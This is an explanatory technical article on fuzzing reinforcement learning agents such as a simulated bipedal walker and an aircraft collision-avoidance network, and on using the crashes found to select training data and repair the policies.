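# Using crashes found by automated testing to make reinforcement learning agents more robust

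## Reinforcement learning agents, crashes and the fuzzers that find them

BipedalWalker, a simulated two-legged robot that has to cross rough ground without falling over, is a standard exercise in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program (the agent) learns by trial and error from numerical rewards. In *Evaluating Fuzz Testing for Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Kang, You and colleagues (2026) ran a well-trained walker on 1,000 randomly drawn terrains. It fell on about 1.6% of them, which is its failure rate. They then tested the same agent with MDPFuzz, a fuzzer, which is a program that generates and mutates test situations to make the agent crash. In twelve hours, MDPFuzz collected 11,945 falls.

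Fuzzing comes from software testing, where a tool flips bits in input files until a program crashes and an engineer then corrects the faulty line of code. The walker's neural network has no such line to correct, because its behaviour depends on some 690,000 numerical weights at once. Correcting it requires further training, and the recorded falls are the obvious material to train on. It is harder to establish whether this training makes the walker fall less often on untested terrains than it is to find the falls.

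### Policies, episodes and training

An agent's policy is the function that picks its action in each state. The walker's policy is a neural network that takes in 24 numbers at every time step and outputs motor speeds for the four hip and knee joints. The inputs include the body angle, the leg angles, the speed, and distance readings of the ground ahead. An episode is one run from a start state to success, failure or a time limit. A crash is an episode that meets a stated failure condition, which for Kang and colleagues' walker is falling within 300 steps.

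After each action the environment returns a reward, a number that is higher for progress and lower for mishaps. Training adjusts the weights to raise the expected total, r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ and so on. The discount factor γ is usually a little below 1, which makes later rewards count for less. The standard mathematical description of such a task is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a transition rule that gives the probability of each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action, not on how the agent got there.

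A crash usually comes some time after the decision that caused it. A walker that hits the ground at step 180 may have misplaced a foot at step 150, after which no sequence of motor speeds would have kept it upright. The fault is the decision that makes failure unavoidable. Fuzzers record crashes but do not locate faults, which makes repair harder because training has to change the decision at step 150.

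How an engineer can use recorded crashes depends on the training algorithm. On-policy algorithms learn only from episodes that the current policy has just produced, so the agent has to run through the dangerous situations again. Proximal Policy Optimization, which trained the driving agent in Kang and colleagues' study, is on-policy. Off-policy algorithms can also learn from what older or different policies did. They store past transitions (state, action, reward, next state) in a replay buffer and draw training batches from it. The walker's algorithm, Truncated Quantile Critics, is off-policy, so an engineer can put crash recordings straight into its buffer.

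In both cases the engineer usually fine-tunes the network, which means training it further after it is finished, typically in small steps and on a narrower set of data. This risks catastrophic forgetting. The walker uses the same weights on every terrain, so an update that teaches it to clear a pit can make it worse at climbing stairs. A situation that the agent handled before the repair but fails in afterward is a regression fault.

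### How MDPFuzz searches

*MDPFuzz* (Pang, Yuan and Wang, 2021) presented the first fuzzing framework for policies of this kind that is black-box, meaning that the fuzzer needs only the sequence of states and the total reward, not the network's weights.

Every fuzzer needs a test oracle, a rule for deciding whether a test has exposed a real weakness. Earlier tools for testing neural networks often counted inconsistency as an error, for example when an image classifier changed its answer after the tester added rain to the picture. Pang and colleagues showed why that rule works poorly for sequential tasks. In 1,000 simulated drives of 100 frames each, they forced the steering hard to one side in a single frame, and none of the drives ended in a collision. Even when they did this in half of the frames, only 11.5% of the drives did. Because a competent policy recovers from most odd decisions,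 their oracle registers only severe outcomes, such as a collision or a fall.

The fuzzer mutates only the start state, since a change halfway through an episode could produce a sequence of events that would never occur. For the walker, the start state is the terrain, encoded as a list of 15 entries, each standing for flat ground, a pit, steps or a stump. The first stretch is always flat, and flat ground separates the obstacles, so that an ideal walker could get across.

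The loop then runs as follows.

1. The fuzzer samples random start states for two hours. Each becomes a seed, a start situation that later tests will mutate. For every seed the fuzzer runs the agent and notes the total reward r, then runs it again from a slightly perturbed start and notes the new reward r′. The difference |r − r′|, divided by the size of the perturbation, is the seed's sensitivity.
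2. It picks a seed at random, with a probability proportional to sensitivity. Where a tiny change in the start swings the reward, further changes have a better chance of bringing out new behaviour.
3. It mutates the seed within the legal limits of the environment.
4. It runs the agent from the mutated start for a fixed number of steps.
5. It applies the oracle, and if the agent crashed, it saves the start state in the list of results.
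6. If the agent did not crash, the fuzzer keeps the mutant as a new seed on either of two grounds: the mutant earned less reward than its parent, or it led the agent through an unfamiliar sequence of states. It discards all other mutants and returns to step 2, until twelve hours have passed.

The reward condition lets the search creep towards failure through a series of near misses. The familiarity condition plays the part that code coverage plays in ordinary fuzzing, where tools favour inputs that exercise parts of a program no earlier input has reached. It is also the expensive part. Comparing one new driving sequence with 1,000 stored ones took Pang and colleagues about 54 seconds. They therefore estimated a probability density over everything seen so far and treated a sequence of low density as unfamiliar. The Markov property makes this manageable, because the density of a whole sequence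 factorises:

p(s₀, …, s_M) = p(s₀) × ∏ p(sₜ, sₜ₊₁) / p(sₜ)

MDPFuzz needs to estimate only two densities, one for single states and one for pairs of consecutive states. It models each as a Gaussian mixture, a weighted sum of ten bell-shaped distributions, and updates both as new sequences arrive. Each check therefore takes a quarter of a second, regardless of how many sequences came before.

In twelve-hour runs on five models, Pang and colleagues found 598 crashes, 129 of them on the walker. They also reported that the fuzzer found far fewer without density guidance.

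### What the replication found

That last result did not hold up. *Policy Testing with MDPFuzz (Replicability Study)* (Mazouni and Gotlieb, 2024) reports several errors in the released code. In a cooperative navigation game, the program stored references to start states instead of copies, so the stored states changed as each episode ran and the seed pool filled with states from the ends of episodes. The sensitivity calculation for the same game computed perturbed start states but never used them. In the walker's code, about one mutation in five changed nothing. The code also departed from the published algorithm by capping the density ratios in the formula above at 1, as though they were probabilities, and updating the mixture models with only a fraction of the states.

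After fixing the bugs, Mazouni and Gotlieb compared MDPFuzz with a simpler version that keeps the sensitivity and reward rules but drops the density calculation. The simpler version found more crashes in three of the four tasks, partly because it ran the same number of tests in less than half the time on those three. Speed cannot be the whole explanation, though. They also rewrote both programs from the published description and ran each for 5,000 tests on each of seven tasks. The simpler version never found fewer crashes, and it found 33% more on the driving task and 175% more on an aircraft collision-avoidance task. They tried twenty other settings of the mixture models, and none made the density guidance helpful.

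The results for the rest of the design were better. Both versions beat random testing in six of the seven tasks, so sensitivity and falling reward seem to guide the search towards crashes, although the comparison does not show how much each contributes. The exception was a lunar landing task with a failure rate of about 0.5%, where neither version beat random testing.

Kang and colleagues used an updated MDPFuzz for this reason. They found 11,945 falls, compared with the 129 Pang and colleagues originally found, mostly because they ran far more tests (359,301, compared with 6,695 mutations). The share of tests that ended in a fall rose much less, from 1.9% to 3.3%.

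### Other fuzzers

Later fuzzers mostly try to find more varied crashes. *Curiosity-Driven Testing for Sequential Decision-Making Process* (He, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes CureFuzz, which measures novelty with two small neural networks. One has fixed random weights and the other learns to copy its outputs, so a large copying error indicates a state unlike those reached in earlier tests. CureFuzz favours seeds with high novelty, low reward and high sensitivity.

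*Generative model-based testing on decision-making policies* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2023) presents G-Model, which replaces mutation with a diffusion model, a type of generator best known for producing images. The model first learns what normal test situations look like, and is then tuned with rewards for tests that end in unfamiliar states.

To save time, SeqDivFuzz uses a neural network to compare the running episode with earlier ones and abandons the test if they are too similar.

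QDFuzz is based on quality-diversity search, which *Testing for Fault Diversity in Reinforcement Learning* (Mazouni, Spieker and colleagues, 2024) introduced to policy testing. The method sorts episodes into a grid by how the agent behaved (for the walker, how far it got and how it held its body) and keeps the lowest-reward test in each cell. A journal version by Mazouni, Gotlieb and colleagues extends it to stochastic environments.

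Random testing draws start situations without guidance. It is the baseline every other method should beat, but many papers leave it out.

Kang and colleagues ran all six on the walker with the same 1,000 seeds for twelve hours each, and averaged the results over five runs. They counted a crash as unique if its seed or trajectory differed from those already recorded. To exclude terrains that no robot could cross, they had a second, independently trained policy attempt each terrain, and kept the crash only if that policy succeeded.

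| Fuzzer | Tests run | Unique crashes | Crashes per 100 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz (updated) | 359,301 | 11,945 | 3.3 |
| Random testing | 444,764 | 8,026 | 1.8 |
| QDFuzz | 131,919 | 7,330 | 5.6 |
| G-Model | 100,906 | 1,050 | 1.0 |
| CureFuzz | 87,379 | 1,000 | 1.1 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 7,413 | 97 | 1.3 |

Random testing comes second because each test takes very little computation. G-Model, CureFuzz and SeqDivFuzz found fewer crashes per test than random testing, though their designers were not trying to maximize the number of crashes. Guidance helped more on the CARLA driving simulator, where a test situation has 66 dimensions instead of 15. MDPFuzz averaged 291 crashes there and random testing 157, though MDPFuzz's results varied widely between runs.

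Such rankings depend heavily on the set-up. In He and colleagues' own experiments, CureFuzz found 658 crashes on the walker and the original, slower version of MDPFuzz found 126, the reverse of their order in the table. Kang and colleagues also observed that CureFuzz retires seeds aggressively and ran out of them within eight hours.

### From crashes back to the agent

A list of crashes can be used to repair a trained policy, which means changing it so that it no longer fails on those crashes, without training it from scratch. The process repeats four stages: find, select, repair and retest.

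After the fuzzer finds crashes, the engineer selects some of them, because there are far more than training can use and many are repetitive. Kang and colleagues' repair buffer had room for 10,000 transitions from crashes. A fall after 100 steps supplies 100 transitions, so about a hundred such falls would fill it, out of the thousands available. The engineer then fine-tunes the policy on the chosen crashes. A recording of a fall contains only what the agent did wrong, so the training signal has to come from a person who labels the right action, from the reward function, or from another policy that copes with the same terrain.

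To retest a repaired agent, most researchers run the same fuzzer on it again and count the crashes. Early results by this measure were encouraging, with the number of crashes found falling by 79% for MDPFuzz and 73% for CureFuzz. This method, called self-fuzzer evaluation, repeats the search that supplied the training data. Cross-fuzzer evaluation uses a fuzzer that played no part in the repair. Testing the agent on a fresh random sample of situations gives its new failure rate and exposes regression faults. Fine-tuning also changes the policy, so the agent may crash in different situations, and finding those crashes takes another round of testing and repair.

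## Choosing which crashes to train on

Filling the repair buffer with 100 falls chosen at random from the 11,945 that MDPFuzz found would waste much of the space. Some crashes were unavoidable, and training on them can only teach the agent that the situation is bad. Many others are nearly identical, and crashes recorded before the agent's latest round of training may no longer happen. This section covers how to select whole episodes. Finding the faulty decision within an episode, or the boundary states from which the agent could still have either crashed or avoided crashing, is a separate task.

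### Checking avoidability with a second policy

If a test starts a car at full speed one metre behind a parked lorry, the car will crash whatever the policy does. A person can see that at once, but can't check thousands of subtler cases, each defined by 66 numbers. There is no fast general method either. *Automatic Metamorphic Test Oracles for Action-Policy Testing* (Eisenhut, Torralba and colleagues, 2023) points out that deciding whether a policy could have done better from a given state is as hard as optimal planning. Testers therefore rely on shortcuts that give an answer in only some cases.

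Kang and colleagues count a crash only if a second policy succeeds. This is a form of differential testing, which runs two programs on the same input and looks for disagreement. For the walker, they used a validation policy trained with Soft Actor-Critic, which never fell in random testing. For MountainCar, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way out of a valley, they used a Proximal Policy Optimization policy that also never failed. For the CARLA driving simulator, they used CaRL, which failed 2.5% of random tests, compared with 7.2% for the agent under test.

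If the validation policy succeeds, the crash was avoidable, because the policy's actions avoided it, although luck may have helped in a noisy simulator. If it fails, that is only weak evidence that the crash was unavoidable. The check therefore excludes almost all impossible situations, but it also discards every crash that the two policies share, including avoidable ones.

Some of those shared crashes may be worth training on. In *Failure-Based Testing for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Meng and Zheng (2026) trained agents for three control tasks, using three algorithms for each task. Within a task, the failures tended to form compact blocks in the same region of the test space, whichever algorithm had trained the agent. That region was usually where the task was hardest. If a validation policy were weak in the same region, the filter would discard the whole block.

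The 0% failure rates make this less likely but don't rule it out. Even a policy with no failures in 1,000 random draws could have a true failure rate of about 0.3%, and fuzzers search for hard situations instead of drawing at random. On the walker, if the flat ground between obstacles makes every terrain crossable, as intended, then every fall is avoidable and the filter removes only crashes that reveal real weaknesses. In CARLA, some crashes may be unavoidable, so the filter is much more useful there.

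Lin and colleagues checked the whole test space in advance instead of checking each crash. They call a test valid if some sequence of actions passes it, and they confirmed that the hardest tests in the permitted range were solvable. This works when someone can identify the hardest test. In the Cart Pole task, where a cart has to balance a pole, it is the one that starts furthest off balance and moving fastest, but the worst possible traffic scene is much harder to identify.

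Training a second policy can take a lot of computation. *Learning from the Test* (He, Shi and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of it by training a "challenger" on the fuzzer's existing logs with offline reinforcement learning, which learns from stored transitions without running new episodes. The best challengers performed about as well as the agents they came from. On Walker2D, another two-legged robot, they averaged a reward of 4,004, compared with 3,926 for the agents. A situation counts as a weakness if the challenger earns more reward there than the agent does.

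The search then favours situations with high regret:

regret = exp(R_challenger − R_agent)

Regret exceeds 1 only when the challenger does better than the other policy. A situation that defeats both policies equally scores 1, however badly they do, so the search doesn't favor hopeless cases. When He and colleagues removed regret from the search, it found 2,238 weaknesses on Acrobot, a swinging two-link pendulum, down from 5,450.

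An engineer could rank recorded crashes by the same score, and each high-ranking crash would come with a recording of better behaviour. But the challenger learned from the tested agent's episodes, so it is more likely than an independent policy to share that agent's blind spots. He and colleagues also counted any difference in reward, however small, so a "weakness" can be a slightly slower walk. Anyone repairing crashes would have to select only cases where the agent failed. For noisy environments, they ran each policy five times and reported a weakness only if a rank-based significance test favoured the challenger at the 5% level.

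### Checking avoidability with an easier situation

*Metamorphic Relations via Relaxations* (Eniser, Gros and colleagues, 2022) shows how to prove, without a second policy, that some crashes were avoidable. Its framework, π-fuzz, compares pairs of states. A state s′ relaxes a state s if every solution for s also works for s′. For example, removing a parked car from a road relaxes the original road, since any route that avoided all the cars still does. If the agent gets down the full road but crashes on the emptier one, it could have avoided the crash by driving as it did on the full road.

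Eniser, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Using Action-Policy Testing in RL to Reduce the Number of Bugs*, extended the idea from crashes to any loss of reward. If s′ relaxes s, a sound policy should satisfy

E[r(τ) | s₀ = s′] ≥ E[r(τ) | s₀ = s]

Here τ is an episode run by the policy, r(τ) is its total discounted reward, s₀ is its start state, and E is the average over many episodes.

A violation proves a weakness because it means that some other policy would have done better from s′, even if we don't know which one. V*(s) is the best average reward that any policy could earn from s, so the agent's own average from s cannot exceed it. Since every solution for s also works for s′, V*(s′) is at least V*(s). So if the agent earns less from s′ than from s, it earns less than V*(s′).

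Computing exact averages would take infinitely many episodes, so Eniser and colleagues run the policy N times from each of the two states and report s′ only if the reward from s′ was lower in all N pairs of runs. If the two states were equally good and ties never occurred, s′ would get the lower reward in each pair of runs half the time, so the probability of a false alarm would be 1/2ᴺ. For N = 5 that is 1 in 32, or about 31 false alarms among 1,000 equally good pairs of states. For N = 10 it is about one false alarm.

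The method can confirm that a crash was avoidable, but if the agent also fails in the harder situation, the question stays open. Someone also has to supply the relaxations. The original ones, for three simple games, were designed by hand to make obstacles easier to avoid. Eisenhut and colleagues found ways to generate them automatically in classical planning, where the tester has a complete symbolic description of the task. Relaxations are harder to design for walking robots. Removing a stump may not make the task easier, because a walker that used to step on the stump loses a foothold. Filling in a pit that the walker used to clear is a safer relaxation.

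The two checks work well together. Differential testing would discard a crash that the validation policy shares, but comparing that crash with a harder situation can still show the engineer that it was avoidable.

### Near-copies and measures of diversity

A walker that falls at the third obstacle never reaches the later ones, so it falls in exactly the same way if the fuzzer swaps a distant pit for a set of steps. Under Kang and colleagues' definition, this is still another unique crash because the start situation is new.

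They therefore also measured diversity by counting clusters. Input diversity is the number of clusters among the start situations that led to crashes, and output diversity is the number among the resulting trajectories. For both, they compressed the data, then chose the number of clusters by how cleanly the clusters separated. The walker results, averaged over five runs, were as follows.

| Fuzzer | Unique crashes | Input clusters | Output clusters |
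|---|---|---|---|
| MDPFuzz | 11,945 | 2.0 | 13.0 |
| Random testing | 8,026 | 2.0 | 15.8 |
| QDFuzz | 7,330 | 2.0 | 16.4 |
| G-Model | 1,050 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| CureFuzz | 1,000 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| SeqDivFuzz | 97 | 8.0 | 2.0 |

MDPFuzz found over a hundred times as many crashes as SeqDivFuzz, in more varied trajectories but from less varied terrains. QDFuzz found fewer crashes than MDPFuzz but more kinds of fall. For choosing crashes to use in repair, variety of trajectories is probably a better guide than variety of terrains, because different terrains that cause the same stumble call for the same correction. Kang and colleagues examined four falls to check whether those in the same cluster were alike. Two from one cluster were forward falls after unstable footing at low speed, and two from another were backward falls after a failed recovery.

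The scores are rough, though. The separation measure needs at least two clusters, so 2.0 is probably the lowest possible value. SeqDivFuzz's 8.0 has a standard deviation of about 6, and across all three tasks the differences in input diversity between fuzzers were not statistically significant. A set of 97 crashes is also less likely to include 13 kinds of fall than a set of 11,945.

Other measures can lead to a different conclusion. Mazouni and colleagues counted how many cells of a behaviour grid contained at least one failure, and measured how far apart the failures' final states were. On a lunar landing task, their quality-diversity search found failures in 189% more cells than random testing, but the final states were up to 30% less spread out. They explain that the lander touched down in many different ways and then hit the same edge of the landscape. These failures could count as one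 weakness or many, depending on which part of the episode training has to change.

How finely the weaknesses are grouped matters just as much. He et al. found 3,752 weaknesses on MountainCar, which fell into 58 cells when they divided the start states into a grid. On Hopper, a one-legged robot whose state has many more dimensions, 1,739 weaknesses filled 1,649 cells, so the grid removed hardly any. They also clustered the trajectories at three thresholds, and Hopper had 1,030 behaviour patterns at the strictest and 57 at the loosest.

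*DREAMTEST* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that learns a model of the environment from the agent's training log and uses it to predict which tests will fail. To compare this tool with other methods, the researchers divide the failures found into k groups, for every k from 2 to 40, and report how many groups each method's failures fall into. On a simulated driving task, some rival methods covered more groups when k was small and DreamTest covered more when k was large, so a single choice of k could have favoured either.

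They also don't count a failure as new if it matches one already in the training log to four decimal places. When DreamTest guided a genetic search on the driving task, an average of 36.8 of the 50 proposed tests failed, but this rule removed 33.0 of those as exact replays of known failures.

Searches that return to known failures also miss others. On Cart Pole, Lin and colleagues found that the quality-diversity method behind QDFuzz kept mutating failures it had already found and missed a group in which the cart starts at the far left, almost at rest. They found both blocks of failures and isolated failures scattered across the test space. A few examples may represent a block well enough, but a random draw can easily miss an isolated failure, so it makes sense to keep every isolated failure that passes the other checks.

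### Combining crashes from several fuzzers

Kang and colleagues found that, on all three tasks, the start situations that led to crashes barely overlapped between fuzzers. They conclude that each fuzzer explores a different region and misses large areas, and they recommend pairing a fast fuzzer such as MDPFuzz with a diversity-driven one such as QDFuzz.

The advice is sensible, but the overlap figure is weaker evidence for it than it looks. There are 4¹⁵, or about 1.07 billion, possible walker terrains. At a failure rate of 1.6%, around 17 million of them make the agent fall. If MDPFuzz and random testing had each drawn their crashes at random from those 17 million, they would share about six on average. Chance alone would therefore produce almost no overlap in exact terrains, even if both methods kept finding the same few kinds of fall.

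A better check is to cluster the crash trajectories from all the fuzzers together and see whether each fuzzer contributes clusters that the others lack. Counting each fuzzer's clusters separately can't show this, because MDPFuzz's 13 kinds of fall might all be among QDFuzz's 16. Crashes from random testing belong in the comparison too, because in Lin and colleagues' experiments random testing spread its tests more widely than MDPFuzz, CureFuzz, G-Model and the quality-diversity search on all four tasks.

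More variety isn't always better, however. Kang and colleagues warn that training on highly abnormal crashes can make the repaired agent worse in other situations, and advise engineers to prefer representative ones. Only cross-fuzzer evaluation can show which fuzzer's crashes lead to the best repairs.

### Crashes that no longer occur

Training logs provide failures without extra testing. However, the early failures come from an agent that was still learning and choosing some actions at random to explore, rather than from the trained agent that the engineer wants to repair.

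*A Search-Based Testing Approach for Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Zolfagharian, Abdellatif and colleagues, 2023) reduces the number of outdated failures by sampling later episodes more often. It draws episode i with probability proportional to i, so about three quarters of the draws come from the second half of training. This method doesn't identify which failures are outdated.

Xu and colleagues identified them by rerunning the logged tests with the final agent. Between 2% and 10% of the outcomes changed. Because most logged tests were passes, this range may understate the effect on failures, which are what matter to an engineer choosing crashes. The second column below is estimated from the failure rates that Xu and colleagues give.

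| Task | Recorded failures | Now pass | Recorded passes that now fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parking | about 118 of 4,547 | 71 | 20 |
| Humanoid robot | about 746 of 10,658 | 439 | 406 |
| Driving | about 594 of 5,162 | 227 | 291 |

Roughly 60% of the recorded failures in parking, 59% on the humanoid and 38% in driving did not happen again. Some of these changes are probably due to chance, because Xu and colleagues ran each test only once, and they acknowledge that single-run labels are noisy. Running each test several times and recording how often it fails would be more reliable. They also did not retrain any agents, so their results don't show how much fresh labels improve a repair.

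A fuzzer's list of crashes goes out of date once the engineer fine-tunes the agent. Rerunning all 11,945 of MDPFuzz's falls to update the list would take only about 3% as many runs as the search that found them. The engineer also has reason to rerun some cases the agent passed, because rerunning only the old crashes would miss new ones (see the last column of the table). For this reason, Eniser and colleagues repeatedly test their whole pool of state pairs during training.

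### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to show the order of the work. An engineer has 1,000 walker crashes and room in the buffer for 100. Fuzzing the current agent produced 850 of the crashes, and the other 150 date from before the last round of fine-tuning.

1. The engineer runs the current agent three times on each terrain and keeps those where it falls at least twice. It now crosses 80 of the 150 older terrains, which leaves 920 crashes.
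2. The engineer ignores any obstacles too far beyond the fall for the walker to have sensed, and merges terrains that are otherwise identical. This leaves 540.
3. A second policy tries all 540. It crosses 490 and falls on 50.
4. For each of those 50, the engineer digs an extra pit before the place where the agent fell. The agent crosses 11 of these harder terrains, so its falls on the easier versions were avoidable. The other 39 go on a separate list. They may include the most serious weaknesses, but there is no successful run to learn from yet.
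5. The engineer clusters the trajectories of the remaining 501 crashes and gets nine groups, with 310, 80, 45, 30, 14, 10, 6, 3 and 3 members.
6. Taking at most 16 crashes from each group gives exactly 100. A random draw would have taken about 62 from the largest group, and would have missed each of the two smallest about half the time.

The 401 remaining crashes can be used to check whether the repair carries over to falls the agent didn't train on. The limit of 16 gives rare kinds of fall far more weight than their numbers would, which suits an engineer who wants to remove as many different weaknesses as possible. If the aim is to lower the failure rate on ordinary terrain, weighting each group by how often its crashes occur in random testing would be better.

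## Fine-tuning on crashes with corrected actions or weighted replay

An engineer can add the correct action to the recording of a fall and train the network to copy that action. Or the engineer can leave the recording unchanged and rely on the final penalty to mark the earlier actions as bad. Correcting the actions takes far more human work but gives the network much clearer information.

### Labelling crash frames by hand

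Pang and colleagues tried hand labelling on ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The original system looks up its advice in a large table, so engineers trained 45 small neural networks to reproduce the table using less memory, one for each class of encounter. According to *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* (2023), each network takes five measurements of the encounter and scores five advisories: stay on course, turn weakly left or right, or turn strongly left or right. The system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. Each network has about 13,300 weights, compared with the walker's 690,000.

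MDPFuzz varied the starting positions and speeds of the aircraft and recorded a crash whenever they collided. Pang and colleagues then built a training set from 13,600 frames of crashes, equivalent to 136 flights of 100 frames each, and 13,600 frames from randomly sampled flights. They labelled the crash frames by hand with the advisory that would have avoided the collision. The randomly sampled frames help preserve the networks' ordinary behaviour.

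Fine-tuning of this kind minimises a sum of two errors:

L(θ) = Σ_crash ℓ(f_θ(s), a\*) + Σ_ordinary ℓ(f_θ(s), a₀)

Here f_θ(s) is the network's output in state s when its weights are θ, a\* is the corrected action, a₀ is the action to preserve, and ℓ is a penalty that grows as the output moves away from the label. The unrepaired network can supply a₀. *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks* describes a separate ACAS Xu repair that used random inputs and the original network's scores because the original training data were unavailable.

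After the repair, a new 12-hour run of MDPFuzz found 29 crashes, down 79% from 139. Random variation between runs cannot explain a drop that large, because three runs on the unrepaired networks averaged 135.7 crashes with a standard deviation of 12.7. However, Pang and colleagues report only one repair, so it is unclear how much the result would vary across repeated fine-tuning runs.

They also compared the mean reward on 3,000 random starts that had not led to crashes, which was 30.73 before the repair and 30.74 after it. This rules out widespread damage, but not a few regression faults. If a collision wiped out a flight's whole reward of about 30, one new collision in 3,000 flights would lower the mean by only 0.01, and slightly better advice on the other flights could offset that drop.

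He and colleagues repeated the procedure with CureFuzz. They ran the fuzzer five times, took the run with the median number of crashes, and inspected those crashes by hand to identify the right actions. CureFuzz then found 55 crashes in the repaired networks, which they report as a 73% reduction. That implies the median run had about 204 crashes, which is hard to reconcile with the five-run average of 268, with a margin of error of 27. Measured against that average, the reduction would be 79%, the same as for MDPFuzz.

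The 55 remaining crashes were of four types, where a type is one cell of a grid over the state space. Before the repair, CureFuzz had found 12 to 17 types, depending on how fine the grid was. The repair may have removed some types entirely, although fewer crashes would usually cover fewer types anyway.

Li and colleagues used the failures that G-Model found to repair the policies they tested. They report a larger gain in robustness than the baseline method achieved, which is some evidence that the choice of crashes affects how well the repair works.

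The reductions of 79% and 73% were both measured with MDPFuzz, the same fuzzer that found the crashes used for fine-tuning. If MDPFuzz tends to search only some kinds of encounter, a repair that fixed only those would score as well as one that fixed every kind. Neither experiment included a control network fine-tuned only on ordinary frames, so some of the improvement could have come from the extra training.

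*Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) compares fine-tuning on successful runs with fine-tuning on recordings of recoveries from errors, using AI agents that carry out long tasks across several computer applications. Fine-tuning on successful runs raised the agent's score for recovering from its own errors from 19.9% to 23.6%, while fine-tuning on recoveries from the same workflows raised it to 35.2%. The recovery recordings also helped more when the agent started with no error to fix. The share of tasks it completed in at least one of three attempts rose from 9.2% to 24.5%, compared with 13.8% after training on successful runs. These agents have little in common with ACAS Xu, but the result suggests that training from states where something has already gone wrong adds a benefit that training on successful runs doesn't provide, at least when the data show how to recover.

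### Why labels are harder to supply for a walker

The ACAS Xu networks learned from labelled examples rather than by reinforcement learning, so repairing them meant more of the same training, with better labels for selected inputs. The walker has no table of correct actions, so a person would have to invent them.

Labelling was considerable work even for ACAS Xu, where each label is one of only five advisories. At five seconds a frame, 13,600 labels would take about 19 hours. A hundred walker falls of 100 steps each would need 10,000 labels, each consisting of four motor speeds, and few people could say what speed the left knee should have had at a given step.

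A corrected action also changes the states that follow it. Suppose an aircraft flies straight from frame 1 to a collision at frame 90, and the label at frame 20 is a strong left turn. Once the repaired network turns at frame 20, the aircraft soon reaches positions that are not in the recording, where the network has to rely on what it learned elsewhere. The labels for frames 21 to 90 help only if the network turns late, and in the last few frames there may be no advisory that avoids the collision.

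This probably mattered little for many of the ACAS Xu crashes. Pang and colleagues noticed that many began with the two aircraft on course to collide unless one turned, so an early turn would often have been enough. But a walker that places its foot differently at step 150 needs a different movement at step 151, and another at step 152, so the engineer would have to run the repaired walker, label the new states it reached, and fine-tune again, perhaps several times.

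For agents like the walker, the algorithm also trains a second network, the critic, to estimate how good each action is. Supervised fine-tuning changes the policy network but not the critic. If the engineer later resumes reinforcement learning, the critic may still assign the old action a high value and so move the policy back towards it.

Software can do some of the labelling. *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* (Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues, 2024) uses fuzzing to find safe behaviour to copy, and *Agentic-Teacher* (2026) uses a coding agent to correct failed robot runs.

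### Giving crashes extra weight in the replay buffer

Weighted replay needs no labels. The engineer puts the crash recordings into the replay buffer, makes the algorithm draw them more often than other transitions, and continues training with the usual reward. In July 2026, Kang and colleagues published a recipe with all the main settings:

1. Split the crash episodes into single transitions, normally with an added flag that marks the end of an episode.
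2. Fill the buffer with 10,000 crash transitions and 90,000 normal ones, which they drew uniformly from the agent's original training data.
3. Give each crash transition a sampling weight of 10 and each normal one a weight of 1.
4. Make 50,000 updates at a learning rate of 10⁻⁷, without running any new episodes.

Crash transitions make up 10% of this buffer, but the algorithm draws them much more often than that:

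(10,000 × 10) / (10,000 × 10 + 90,000 × 1) = 100,000 / 190,000 ≈ 53%

So slightly more than half of the training samples come from crashes, close to the 50% in the ACAS Xu repair. At the walker's usual failure rate, crash episodes supply at most about 1.6% of its experience, since a fall cuts the episode short. Crash data is therefore at least 33 times as common in the training samples as in the walker's normal experience.

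Training also draws the same transitions repeatedly. With 256 transitions per update, a common setting, 50,000 updates would draw 12.8 million samples. Each crash transition would appear about 670 times and each normal one about 67 times. This repetition makes it important to remove near-copies beforehand, because if the buffer held ten versions of the same fall, each step of that fall would be drawn almost 7,000 times.

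The 90,000 "normal" transitions may include failures. If the original training data include the early stages of training, some of these transitions come from a walker that could barely stand. To preserve the finished walker's behavior, an engineer could run it on random terrains and store those episodes instead.

Kang and colleagues tried the method only on the walker. They considered MountainCar so simple that the agent might overfit, and CARLA would have needed more than a month of training. Each fuzzer retested the walker that had been repaired using its crashes, and found between 0% and 41.5% fewer crashes than before.

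### What the agent learns from a crash

The critic estimates Q(s, a), the total discounted reward to expect after taking action a in state s. For each transition it draws, training moves this estimate towards a target:

y = r + γQ(s′, π(s′))

Here r is the recorded reward, s′ is the next state and π(s′) is the action the current policy would take there. If the episode ended with this transition, the target is just r. Training then adjusts the policy towards actions for which the critic predicts higher values. The walker's algorithm follows the same principle but uses several critics and discards their highest predictions.

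In the standard walker task, the agent loses 100 points for falling. In the earlier example, the walker misplaces a foot at step 150 and hits the ground at step 180. Updates on the final transition pull its value estimate towards −100. If we ignore the small rewards along the way and set γ = 0.99, updates on the transition before it pull that estimate towards −99, and the penalty shrinks by another 1% with each earlier step. At step 150 it is about −74, which is still enough to mark the step as bad.

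An engineer who wants to fit more falls into the buffer can therefore cut the early part of each recording, but should keep every step from the fault to the fall. Without those 30 steps, training can't propagate the penalty back to the decision that caused the fall.

The critic now has data showing that one action at step 150 was bad, but none on any other action in that state. Ruling out one of five advisories leaves only four, but four motors with even ten speed settings each give 10,000 combinations, so ruling one out leaves 9,999. The policy will move away from the bad action in a direction that depends on what the critic has learned from similar states. The new action may well be better if the buffer contains successful steps from similar footing, but otherwise there is no basis for expecting an improvement.

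*FAR* (2026) describes a robot arm whose gripper reached for a can and pushed it away. A comparison method steered the next attempt away from the failed movement, but this was little help in reaching the can because the can had moved.

The critic's wrong estimates can also go uncorrected, because Kang and colleagues' 50,000 updates use only stored data. When the critic overrates an action in ordinary training, the agent tries it, gets a poor reward, and the estimate comes down. Here, nothing lowers the estimate if the buffer doesn't contain that action, and the policy may then drift towards it.

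If a second policy crossed the terrain where the walker fell, off-policy training lets the engineer add that run to the buffer too, so the critic trains on a good action as well as the bad one. The validation policy has already produced such a run for every crash that passed the avoidability check.

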